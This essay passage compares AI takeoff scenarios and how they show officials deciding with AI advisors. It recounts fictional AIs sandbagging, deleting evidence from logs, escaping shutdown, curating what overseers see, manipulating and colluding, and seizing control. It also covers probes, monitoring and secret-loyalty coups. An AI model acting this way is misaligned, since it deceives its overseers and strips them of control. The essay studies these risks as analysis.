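# How AI takeoff scenarios portray government decisions made with AI advisors

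## The scenarios and essays compared

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence might pass from roughly human-level ability to abilities far beyond it. Takeoff scenarios are detailed stories about how this might happen. Forecasters and policy institutes published a number of them between 2023 and 2026, and strategists wrote essays about takeoff. In many of the scenarios, a government must quickly make a major decision about systems its officials barely understand, such as whether to switch off the country's best AI or sign a treaty with China. In several, the officials ask an AI for advice.

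The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that produced it. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's drafts to make them more engaging. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project. By August 2026, Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, put the readership in the millions. One reader was Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look*. As vice president, he might take part in meetings like those the scenario describes.

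### Takeoff, the progress multiplier and alignment

Most takeoff scenarios depend on an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. Better systems do the research faster, and the research produces better systems, until something the loop depends on runs out. The end point is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

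*AI 2027* has two endings, a race and a slowdown, which diverge at a single committee vote. In the race ending, the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, has an AI that outdoes the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence by December. *AI 2027* says progress over that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. In a November 2025 note, the AI Futures Project added that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

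To put a number on the speed-up, Kokotajlo and colleagues use a progress multiplier: how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than they would without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week of work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. That sounds harmless, but the number grows. By the time OpenBrain has an AI better than any human at AI research as a whole, the multiplier stands at 25 in the AI Futures Project's summary of the story. Imagine a committee that takes four weeks to decide what to do about that AI. Meanwhile algorithms advance by

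4 weeks × 25 = 100 weeks,

or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

This somewhat overstates the committee's problem, because the multiplier covers only algorithms. The authors attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace. Overall progress therefore runs at roughly (25 + 1) / 2 = 13 times the normal rate, so AI advances by about one year of normal progress during the month of deliberation, instead of two.

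The multiplier is also a relative speed, and it doesn't imply that the gains continue forever. In the authors' example, the computation needed to train a model of GPT-4's class halves every year. When the multiplier jumps to 100, that requirement starts halving every 3.65 days. But after perhaps five to ten halvings, which take a few weeks, the AIs reach the same limits that human researchers would have reached in five to ten years.

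An AI is aligned if it has the goals its developers intended, and misaligned if it does not. Developers can write down the goals and rules they want and train a system on them, but Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that developers have no way to check whether the training worked. They can observe only the system's behavior, and a system that obeys the rules only during tests may look exactly like one that has adopted them. Anyone who relies on an AI advisor (any AI system that officials consult for analysis, forecasts, options or recommendations) faces the same problem, usually with less technical knowledge than the developers have.

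### The works side by side

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released a second large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is 90 pages long, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a shorter story on the AI Futures Project's blog, came out between the two. It keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but makes two main changes. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4, the misaligned system that OpenBrain shuts down in the slowdown ending, resists.

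*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios. They vary mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control the technology.

The comparison also includes two earlier works because they argue about the same decisions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote the essay *How We Could Stumble into AI Catastrophe* in January 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024.

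| Work | Purpose | Who governs AI | What the AI advisor does | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How We Could Stumble into AI Catastrophe*, Karnofsky, January 2023, one essay | Show how ordinary commercial incentives could end badly | Competing companies | No advisor to officials; AIs do commercial and research work | Misaligned AIs take over |
| *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner, June 2024, about 165 pages | Argue for an American lead and much tighter security | A US government project | AIs chiefly automate research, including work on alignment | The US secures its lead, then offers rivals a deal |
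| *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025, about 50 pages | Forecast | OpenBrain, then an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials | Race: a misaligned AI guides policymakers and the military. Slowdown: an aligned AI advises the committee | Race: the AI kills everyone. Slowdown: the committee holds power and mostly uses it well |
| *Advanced AI*, Özcan and colleagues, July 2025, five scenarios with ten endings | Let officials test policies against several futures | One dominant actor or many rivals | Varies; mostly narrow tools where progress stalls | Anything from an AI winter to an intelligence explosion |
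| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, AI Futures Project, early 2026, about 6,000 words | Variation on the *AI 2027* forecast | Three US companies, then increasingly the White House | Rival AIs test each other's alignment for the government | A misaligned AI survives its shutdown and courts foreign governments |
| *AI 2040: Plan A*, AI Futures Project, July 2026, 90 pages | Recommendation | The US and China jointly; aligned AIs later get the last word on matters such as nuclear launch | Forecasts the results of policies for voters, politicians and the press | Aligned superintelligence in 2040 |

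### Forecasts, recommendations and essays

Some of these scenarios and essays are not predictions, but *AI 2027* is a forecast. It aims for predictive accuracy and does not endorse many of the actions in either ending. If its fictional president does something no real president would do, the forecast is wrong at that point, and everything after it is suspect because each month builds on the last. The same is true if a committee is more sensible or more foolish than a real one would be.

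*AI 2040* also goes year by year through invented events, but it is a recommendation written as a story. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that the scenario is deliberately optimistic about the government's choices and assumes the government will take the authors' advice. They want to learn whether the plan would hold up if someone carried it out, an exercise that *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) introduced as a way to find a proposal's weak points. The objection that a real Congress would never pass the plan concerns its chances of adoption rather than whether it would work. In this device, which can be called assumed competence, the government acts well because the author stipulates it, and the story doesn't explain why.

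The stipulation applies only to America. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who wrote a little of *AI 2040* but is not a named author, says America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals still have to behave believably. China's acceptance of a treaty therefore needs an explanation, though the president's offer does not, and a reader who finds that acceptance implausible has found a real fault in the scenario.

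Assumed competence can also hide a mistake in the plan itself. On Lawfare, Kokotajlo said he may regret that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would more realistically come first and would make the deal easier to get. A government that used the scenario as a manual might put off that regulation while it waited for a treaty.

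Strategy essays such as *Situational Awareness* state premises about technology and rivalry and draw conclusions about what governments will or should do. They have no fictional president whose decisions readers can judge, but readers can dispute each premise or conclusion separately. The drawback is that an essay can omit the meeting where officials make a decision, while a story writer has to settle who is in the room, which facts they have, and what they choose.

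The Centre for Future Generations' set of scenarios fits none of these descriptions well. The Centre calls the scenarios "not predictive" and recommends none of them. According to the web version of its *The future of AI*, they are meant for testing a policy against a range of futures to see where it fails. A government that behaves oddly in one of the five scenarios is then a smaller problem, as long as the set as a whole covers what governments might do.

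### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their story forwards from the present, one period at a time, asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. By their own account, they scrapped the draft and started over many times, without trying to reach any particular conclusion. More than a hundred people gave feedback. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the text, according to the AI Futures Project, though its *About Us* page gives only "more than a dozen".

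Each exercise lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It opens in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Past players include researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. Results vary widely between runs. Sometimes inattentive governments cede power to the leading company, and a few runs have escalated to a world war. Because the results vary so much, the exercises cannot have settled how the government in *AI 2027* behaves, and its authors had to choose.

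A scenario written forwards can be unlikely as a whole even if the author chooses the most likely continuation at every step. If each of ten successive steps has an 80% chance, the whole sequence has a chance of about 11%. The AI Futures Project conceded a version of this when a reader wrote an alternative timeline full of outside shocks. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and mass public unrest each have a 30% chance. A story built from the most likely steps would include none of them, yet if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The group raised this to explain why its median dates were later than 2027. It also applies to the politics, because the officials in *AI 2027* face the AI crisis with fewer other emergencies than real officials should expect.

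The authors based their account of 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends in computing power and test scores, and they describe what comes after as much less predictable. Nearly all the large decisions by the American government fall in that later period.

The authors wrote the race ending of AI 2027 first, by following their method. They also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so they wrote the slowdown ending as a new branch, which took several iterations. They describe it as their best guess at how humanity might muddle through, with luck and with virtuous people winning power struggles, and they think it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. Because the two endings answer different questions, their equal prominence on the website does not mean the authors thought them equally likely.

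### From information to negotiation

The AI Futures Project's stories differ, but they put governments through much the same sequence. Officials have to learn what the AI systems can do and whether anything is wrong with them. A human or an AI turns that information into advice, and a person or committee with the authority to act makes a decision. Because other countries are also in the race, the decision usually leads to a negotiation, chiefly with China. Problems at one step carry over into the next, so even a committee with excellent judgment will choose badly if its information is false.

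*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* shows a single AI influencing many of these steps. Agent-4 deletes the most damning evidence from its own logs before government testers see them, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. In China, an allied AI advises the experts interpreting those results and nudges them toward doubt. The American president nonetheless orders Agent-4's shutdown, but copies have already escaped, and Agent-4 soon writes to political leaders in several dozen countries offering help.

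All of this happens under time pressure. The American tests take a week, during which the AIs devise and run hundreds of trials that human researchers would have needed months to formulate. The White House uses the results about as quickly as could be expected, but the United States has still fallen behind China by early November.

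## Who in government is informed and who decides

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the company OpenBrain starts 2027 with a system called Agent-2 that triples the speed of its algorithmic research. OpenBrain decides not to release it. Only about 250 people know everything Agent-2 can do, listed in a footnote as 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials. The officials include 15 in the White House, 10 each at the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and 5 at the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. China also knows because it has several spies in the project.

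This group, called the silo, has far more people building and using Agent-2 than checking it. Of the 200 employees, 140 work on making the models more capable and 10 on alignment. Counting the 5 officials from the Safety Institute, 15 of the 250 people, or 6%, have the job of checking whether Agent-2 is aligned. Nobody on the list comes from Congress, the courts or the State Department.

### From the February memo to the August plans

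OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the executive branch in February because only the executive branch could still stop the company, and it might be displeased to find out some other way. A friendly White House can also cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps hold back competitors. The AI Futures Project explains in a footnote why Congress and the courts can't stop OpenBrain: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop."

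The last reason is partly circular. Congress is uninformed because OpenBrain and the White House withhold information from it, and either could change that with a briefing. The other reasons concern Congress and the courts themselves, and they begin to matter in October, when legislators find out.

Max Harms doubts that the secret would hold as long as it does in *AI 2027*. Harms argues in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as Harms's own view, that companies need to release models to attract talent and investors, and that people love to talk about their successes. Harms expects various officials to have known about Agent-2 for a while, but with little common knowledge, so each might know without being sure who else does. A senator who has heard the rumors could call for a hearing at any time, but might not realize how many colleagues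 are just as worried.

In AI 2027, the officials at the February briefing care most about Agent-2's hacking ability. Agent-2 is a little worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is current. Someone mentions nationalizing OpenBrain, and a staffer writes up the president's options, which range from leaving the company alone to taking it over completely. His advisors come from the tech industry and warn that a takeover would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." The president defers to them and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department. China steals Agent-2 before they can make a difference.

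The first bad advice in the story comes from humans with a stake in the answer. The MIRI critique objects to this scene because deferring to advisors is too sane and predictable for Donald Trump, and because AI would not be his second priority. But Harms finds it plausible that Trump would do nothing, particularly if other matters distracted him. The objection doesn't undermine the story, because the plot depends only on the inaction.

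By May the president and his advisors have seen an early version of the next system, Agent-3, and are the best-informed people in government. They agree that human-level AI is close but disagree about what it implies. The contract now requires security clearances within two months, and the project sidelines or fires some employees who sympathize with AI safety, for fear that they would talk. This removes some of the people most likely to contradict OpenBrain. Britain's AI Safety Institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only external releases as deployment, so the institute doesn't see the models OpenBrain keeps internal.

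In the AI Futures Project's web version, OpenBrain increasingly uses Agent-3 from June for its own strategy, including advice on managing its relationship with the government. Employees are skeptical at first but become less so as Agent-3's short-term advice proves useful. An AI may therefore be influencing what officials hear well before the president consults one.

In August of the AI 2027 scenario, when AIs are doing most of the AI research, the president asks whether they are entirely on America's side, whether it is safe to connect them to military command systems, and how alignment works. OpenBrain replies that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient. AI 2027 doesn't show him putting the same questions to the Safety Institute, whose five officials have been in the silo, the small group informed about OpenBrain's most advanced AI, since January.

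The White House does make contingency plans, most of them about China:

- If America's lead is in danger, the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to hand the trailing companies' datacenters to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.
- As a last resort, the Pentagon prepares plans for physical attacks on Chinese datacenters.
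- Diplomats consider how an arms control treaty for AI might work, though most officials would rather extend America's lead. China's own approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.
- A much smaller group plans for an AI that goes rogue, which officials think unlikely. They and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for any datacenter where someone detects anything suspicious.

A month later OpenBrain's researchers detect a lot that is suspicious, but nobody in the story invokes the shutdown plan. The plan's trigger, "anything suspicious", is loose, so someone has to decide that it applies, and in September the people with the evidence report to the company's executives.

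### The leak and the new committee

Agent-4, the system under suspicion, arrives in September and does a year's worth of algorithmic research every week. The alignment researchers circulate an internal memo on signs that it is working against them, and the safety team asks to take it out of use. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, China's leading AI company, is only two months behind. The leaders are still undecided in October when a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*.

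Congress now sends subpoenas to administration officials, OpenBrain executives and alignment researchers. Many legislators, especially in the opposition, call stopping AI their top priority. Allied governments are furious to learn that Washington had been showing them obsolete models, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. White House officials worry about misalignment and job losses, and that a private company has become too powerful.

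Since 2026 the Defense Department has had a contract with OpenBrain under its Other Transaction Authority, which lets it make deals outside most of the usual procurement rules. The White House responds by expanding that contract to create an Oversight Committee, in which several government employees and the company's leaders jointly manage OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project is "not at all confident" that such a contract is the most likely way to finance the collaboration, and chose it to be specific. A committee created by contract needs no vote in Congress and no Senate confirmation of its members, and the two parties to the contract can change its powers.

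Congress learns the truth but still has no part in the decision. In the slowdown ending, Congress approves some payments for displaced workers, and AI 2027 mentions no bill to control OpenBrain. This fits the scenario's footnote describing the legislature as slow and divided, but it isn't evidence for that claim, since the same people wrote both.

The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, whom it distrusts, but backs down after intense protests by employees. He stays, and the government gets seats on the committee. In the MIRI critique, Harms is skeptical of much else in the politics of *AI 2027* but finds both the committee and the half-nationalization by contract plausible, and expects employees' loyalty to their companies to be a major obstacle to centralization. Harms is less sure that the leak would cause such alarm. In the story, 20% of Americans name AI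 as the country's most important problem. Harms takes this to mean that the vast majority still don't take AI seriously, and expects serious-minded people to dismiss the newspaper's report as hyperbole. With less public anger, the White House would have less reason to create the committee.

### The case for and against Agent-4

The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They have several kinds of evidence, which an appendix to *AI 2027* describes.

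Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 should make them worse at their work, but they improve on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do those tasks badly. The researchers' probes, which are detectors trained to recognize signs of bad behavior in a model's internal activity, repeatedly indicate that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during work that gives it no reason to. The team has also deliberately built misaligned models and found that its current methods would not reliably detect or remove the misalignment.

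The argument is that OpenBrain would probably miss a scheming AI, and that there are signs it has one. The less worried researchers and executives answer that probes and adversarial tests produce false alarms. They say the deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain could be fooled, but not that Agent-4 is fooling it. They are also confident that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm on secure computers with Agent-3 watching.

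The last reply is the weakest because Agent-4 is much smarter than Agent-3 and also runs the company's cybersecurity. The other replies are fair. The committee has no conclusive evidence, and the dispute is about what to do without it.

China makes the choice harder because a slowdown would give up America's two-month lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, which would probably take military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely to opponents of a slowdown. A treaty might have seemed less unlikely if American diplomats had taken up China's overtures in August.

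The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, then offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and more sophisticated monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. A committee member who fears both Agent-4 and China can support this without choosing between the two fears. In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, including a bit of retraining and a change to the Spec, the written document of goals and rules that its AIs are supposed to follow. These fixes remove the warning signs but not the misalignment, so if the committee wanted to reconsider a month later, it would have less evidence of a problem than it had in October.

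In the MIRI critique, Harms predicts that Trump and Xi Jinping, who are used to managing people, would respond to a misaligned AI by asking for better oversight, when the problem calls for a fundamentally different kind of AI. Harms does not hold this view firmly and thinks that people with an engineering background might influence the decision. If Harms is right, the chief executive's compromise, which is a plan for better oversight, would appeal to the officials on the committee as well as to the executives.

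### Six votes to four

The committee in AI 2027 votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. The members have heard the same evidence in both, so the difference is two votes. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are present in the race ending too.

After the slowdown vote, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory bank that its copies share, so that they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. This evidence eventually persuades the company to shut Agent-4 down. The slowdown gives the committee a chance to find out who was right, which it would largely lose by voting to continue.

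How likely is each result? Suppose that ten members vote independently and that each favors slowing with probability *p*. The chance of at least six votes to slow is the sum, for *k* from 6 to 10, of

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of ten.

| Chance that each member favors slowing | Six or more vote to slow | Tie | Six or more vote to continue |
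|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17% | 20% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 25% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 20% | 17% |

A modest change in each member's leaning has a large effect on the result. Raising every member's probability of voting for a slowdown from 0.4 to 0.6, which one alarming newspaper story might do, almost quadruples the chance of a slowdown. Agent-4 is already running, so if the committee needs a majority to change anything, a tie lets Agent-4 continue. Under that rule, a committee of completely undecided members would choose a slowdown only 38% of the time.

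Real committee members don't vote independently, though. They attend the same briefings, so an error or a persuasive speaker can sway all of them at once. Suppose the researchers' briefing is equally likely to succeed or fail. If it succeeds, each member favors slowing with probability 0.8, and if it fails, with probability 0.2. The average probability is still 0.5, but the chance of at least six votes to slow rises from 38% to about 49%. The chance of a 6–4 split either way falls from 41% to 9%, because most of the committee tends to vote the same way. The narrow margins in *AI 2027* therefore suggest members who mostly make up their own minds, or who belong to opposing camps.

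Voting blocs change the odds far more. If four of the ten members are executives who always vote to continue, all six others must vote to slow. If each does so independently with probability 0.6, the chance is 0.6⁶, or about 5%, compared with 63% when all ten members vote that way. Even at 0.9, the chance is only 53%. With five such executives, a vote to slow cannot reach six. The scenario doesn't give the split between officials and executives in October, though that split could decide the outcome whatever the evidence.

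### The committee's later rules

In the slowdown ending, the committee governs for at least another year and grows. OpenBrain has lost ground by replacing Agent-4 with Safer-1, a less capable system that reasons in plain English that people can follow. To protect the American lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act in November 2027 to close the AI projects of the top five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The trailing companies' leaders cooperate in return for concessions, including a place in the merged project. The committee now has five to ten tech executives and five to ten officials, including the president.

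By this time the members have realized that if the AIs follow human orders, someone has to settle whose. The old Spec was vague but implied a chain of command that ended with the company's leaders. The new rules, as the AI Futures Project describes them, are these:

- Any change to the Spec needs the approval of the full committee.
- The AIs give orders that the committee has formally approved priority over orders from individual project leaders, whose own orders outrank those of other people in the project.
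- The AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- Every committee member can read the logs of all interactions with the models, apart from consumers' private data. So can the members' staff and AI assistants.

The logs are meant to stop any committee member from getting superhuman help in a plot against the others. They create an unexpected problem in March 2028, when the vice president is running for president. Safer-3, the latest model, could be the best campaign advisor in the world, but no member can consult it secretly, and the members don't all support the same candidate. Some argue that the sitting government should be able to ask it which policies people want. Others reply that the same argument applies to rival candidates. The committee agrees to give both major parties the same access, partly from idealism and partly because someone might blow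 the whistle if it didn't.

### Whether the rules would stop a power grab

By November 2027, some members are fantasizing about taking over the world. One way would be a secret loyalty, in which someone with access to the training process makes the AIs serve a small group while appearing to obey everyone else. Nobody tries, because some of those who could aren't ruthless enough and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. Safer-1's readable reasoning also makes a secret loyalty much harder to hide.

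Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three dangers. AIs could be secretly loyal to one person. A leader might openly replace human staff and soldiers with AIs that obey only him, so that nobody is left to refuse an illegal order. Or a few people could keep the best AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design to themselves. In a fictional example of how these dangers combine, Dr. Nathan Reeves heads a centralized American AI project in 2030 and replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him. An AI advisor that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation builds this loyalty into the next, and outside testers cannot find it. The military deploys these systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

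The Oversight Committee's rules would seriously hinder Reeves. His rivals could use their AI assistants to search the logs of his conversation with the advisor. The AIs would refuse to alter their successors' goals without approval, and the committee's orders would outrank his. Forethought recommends similar measures, including logging and reviewing how project staff use AI and training AIs to refuse to insert secret loyalties. The resemblance is only weak support for the rules, because the two groups influenced each other. *AI 2027* refers readers to Forethought's paper for more on power grabs, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented on that paper.

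The rules protect much less against the committee as a whole, or against a majority of it. If approval by the full committee requires everyone to agree, one member can block a change to the Spec. If six votes out of ten are enough, as in October, the six could give themselves control and have the AIs treat their order as the highest authority. Forethought wants legislative committees and courts to oversee any centralized project, and legislators from all major parties to know what its AI can do. The Oversight Committee has no such supervision. When the vice president's opponent proposes in 2028 to put the AIs under Congress, the vice president answers that Congress would be too slow, which is also the scenario's reason for leaving Congress out in 2027.

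Merging the AI companies makes hidden loyalties in their systems harder to detect. Several projects of similar ability could inspect each other's systems. Forethought warns that a single project would know far more about creating and detecting such loyalties than any outside inspector, while its own inspections would rely on AIs that might already be disloyal. It also advises militaries to use several suppliers. In *AI 2027*, the merged OpenBrain has no American rival left to check it, and the Pentagon gets first priority on its new robots in May 2028. By then, readable reasoning also offers less protection, because people can't follow Safer-3's thoughts directly and depend on the older Safer-2 to check them.

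Equal access for the campaigns addresses one kind of unfairness, since the opposition candidate gets any advice the president gets on a popular policy and can try to stop him from taking all the credit. But only the administration can act on the advice by governing. Over the summer of 2028, it releases more information and concludes a popular treaty with China. A superhuman AI is also released to the public that summer, with undisclosed instructions to improve how people feel about AI. The vice president goes from trailing badly in March to leading by five points in September. The MIRI critique calls the lack of partisanship before this election "hopium." Harms expects Trump to seek a third term, which would either break up the cooperation or end with Trump having the AIs do whatever it takes to get him reelected.

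The main remaining safeguard for people outside the committee is that an insider might expose a plot. If each member independently had a 10% chance of reporting one, a committee of ten would produce at least one report 65% of the time and a committee of twenty 88% of the time. Staff members can also read the logs, which makes a report more likely. But a faction planning a coup would first try to remove anyone likely to talk, as the project did with safety sympathizers in May 2027. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards in this way. It still expects them to help, since many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and removing a safeguard is difficult when others benefit from it.

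In an appendix on who ends up ruling, the AI Futures Project treats it as plausible either that the committee keeps power permanently or that power returns to the public. A divided committee might let Congress regain influence, because members who object to a plot could alert it and the AIs would not all be working for one side. Power could then spread back to the public. But superintelligence might also offer the members the safest and most convenient route to permanent power that anyone has ever had. Members who had committed crimes would have a further reason to take it, because honest AI investigators might uncover those crimes. The AI Futures Project thinks the main struggle would probably have happened in 2028, and that by 2030 the members would know whether their hold on power was secure, even if nobody outside did. The story covers the fair election of November 2028 but leaves out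 most of that struggle, so readers can't tell how much the committee's rules affected the result.

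## Officials advised by a misaligned AI

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee votes to keep using Agent-4, and American officials then lose control of their country without facing a revolt. They keep their posts and their formal right to say no, but by mid-2028 they almost never use it. In 2030 the AIs kill everyone.

After the vote, Agent-4's main job is to design its successor, Agent-5. It gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and removing threats. OpenBrain's technical monitoring fails to expose this, so from November 2027 officials depend on an AI that seems to be the best employee they have ever had but is working against them.

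### What the committee sees in November

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-5 can read OpenBrain's internal messages and email, and uses them to work out which evidence would make the committee abruptly slow or stop AI development and which would make it more trusting. The committee never sees evidence of the first kind, but quickly receives the second, beautifully presented. The AI Futures Project does not consider the committee hard to persuade, because it has already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind.

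"Nothing bad has happened" is poor evidence, though, because an AI that was waiting for a better moment would also behave well. Suppose a committee member thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI is misaligned. Suppose also that a quiet month has a 99% chance with an aligned AI and a 95% chance with a misaligned one. After a quiet month, the member's estimate should be

(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.99) ≈ 0.39,

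which is hardly lower than before. The fictional committee treats the quiet as reassurance.

Agent-5 then shows the committee what it could do with more autonomy. It could run power plants and datacenters better, lobby the government for OpenBrain, help the military design weapons, and carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China. The committee is jubilant and lets it work in all these areas.

The members could have refused, or asked for evidence that Agent-5 had not helped produce. In the slowdown ending, outside researchers working with older models catch Agent-4 lying, so a similar inquiry in November might have worked here. OpenBrain's own alignment researchers are still sending urgent memos, but the company already ignores many of them, and after losing the October vote the researchers have nobody else to appeal to.

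China's leader offers the president another way out, with unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. He fears that American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with their own case that the AIs are misaligned. Most Americans favor talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the president nods. This advice comes from humans, but they give it after seeing a month of evidence that Agent-5 has arranged. The Chinese warning is one of the few things reaching the president that Agent-5 didn't shape. He has an easy reason to discount it, though, because a country that was losing the race would want a pause whether or not the AIs were misaligned.

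### One advisor for everybody

In December 2027, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress get direct access to Agent-5. OpenBrain and the White House had kept Congress uninformed for most of the year, and Agent-5 now gives its leaders a superb source of information. It appears on video calls as a charismatic avatar, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. Within a few months, most senior officials trust it as an advisor, and losing it would feel to them like losing both their laptop and their best friend.

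Some officials refuse to use Agent-5. Colleagues call them luddites or dinosaurs, and rivals who take its advice outperform them. Each official therefore has a good reason to consult Agent-5 whatever the others do, even if the government as a whole would be safer without it. A rule binding all officials could have removed that pressure, but nobody in the story proposes one.

Agent-5 adjusts its advice and trades favors, for instance by telling one politician what a certain senator wants and suggesting that helping her might win her support. Human lobbyists often do this too, but they don't usually advise both parties to the bargain, and they can't keep track of a whole government. Fifty officials form 1,225 possible pairs, and Agent-5 can look for a useful trade in every one. Separate copies of Agent-5 handle classified work and are supposed to keep it secret, but they have ways to pass on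 anything that would help the other copies.

It is very hard to prove that Agent-5 has adjusted its advice. Suppose the adjustment lowers the chance that an official decides against Agent-5's interests from 50% to 45%. By the usual statistical standards, an investigator would need about 1,600 decisions made with Agent-5's advice and 1,600 similar ones made without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Soon officials make few important decisions without Agent-5's advice. A few people in the story notice that Agent-5 seems to play down arguments for actions that would hurt it, but their evidence is circumstantial, and others dismiss them as conspiracy theorists.

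Officials could probably still switch Agent-5 off in December. The AI Futures Project suggests that Agent-5 could attempt a coup at this point but holds back because humans might well shut it down. Agent-5 cares more about reliability than speed, so it mostly follows the rules and would blackmail a stubborn official only if it were extremely sure of getting away with it. Officials leave it running because the economy is booming and politics has become friendlier. Earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons and market crashes came to nothing, which makes the new warnings easier to ignore. In the story, this is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of keeping control.

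### When approval becomes a formality

By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. They could still refuse one, but to justify refusing they would have to argue against an advisor that is far better than they are at every subject and whose past advice has made them popular. For example, Agent-5 manages the transition so well that people who are losing their jobs are happy to be replaced. Even people who are suspicious of it often soften after long conversations with it.

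Agent-5 next persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and promises better ones within months. Commanders reluctantly take humans out of the loop. In Beijing, Chinese AIs make the same argument. The American and Chinese AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans, and in 2029 they arrange a sham peace treaty.

In *AI 2027*, an official who distrusted Agent-5 in December 2027 could have tried to have it shut down, though that would have done some damage to the economy and the official's career. Once the AIs run the military and the factories that supply it, officials cannot enforce such an order. Officials give the AIs this control voluntarily, on AI advice. In 2030 they are still granting permissions, including for the robot economy to expand into areas where people live. A few months later the AIs release biological weapons.

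### Takeover by stealth

A cautious government would have had less chance in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), a story about a company named OpenMind and its model U3. Its author, Joshua Clymer, is a safety researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI. Early in the story, U3's advice matters mainly inside the company. OpenMind trains U3 to forecast events and the results of experiments, and some of its suggestions begin to sound like those of the most talented staff. Others are opaque and alien but turn out to be right. Before long the staff look at perhaps 1% of the experiments that U3 runs.

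U3 then secretly takes over its creators' infrastructure, builds hidden industrial bases and outpaces the governments that might stop it. It doesn't need a president's approval for most of this, so officials could reject all AI advice and still lose. Better computer security at OpenMind would help them more than better judgment in the cabinet. The two stories therefore call for different precautions, and a government can't know in advance which one it will face.

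Clymer calls the story a worst nightmare and not a prediction. In an interview on Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, Clymer put the chance of some kind of AI takeover at about 40%.

### How much persuasion the story needs

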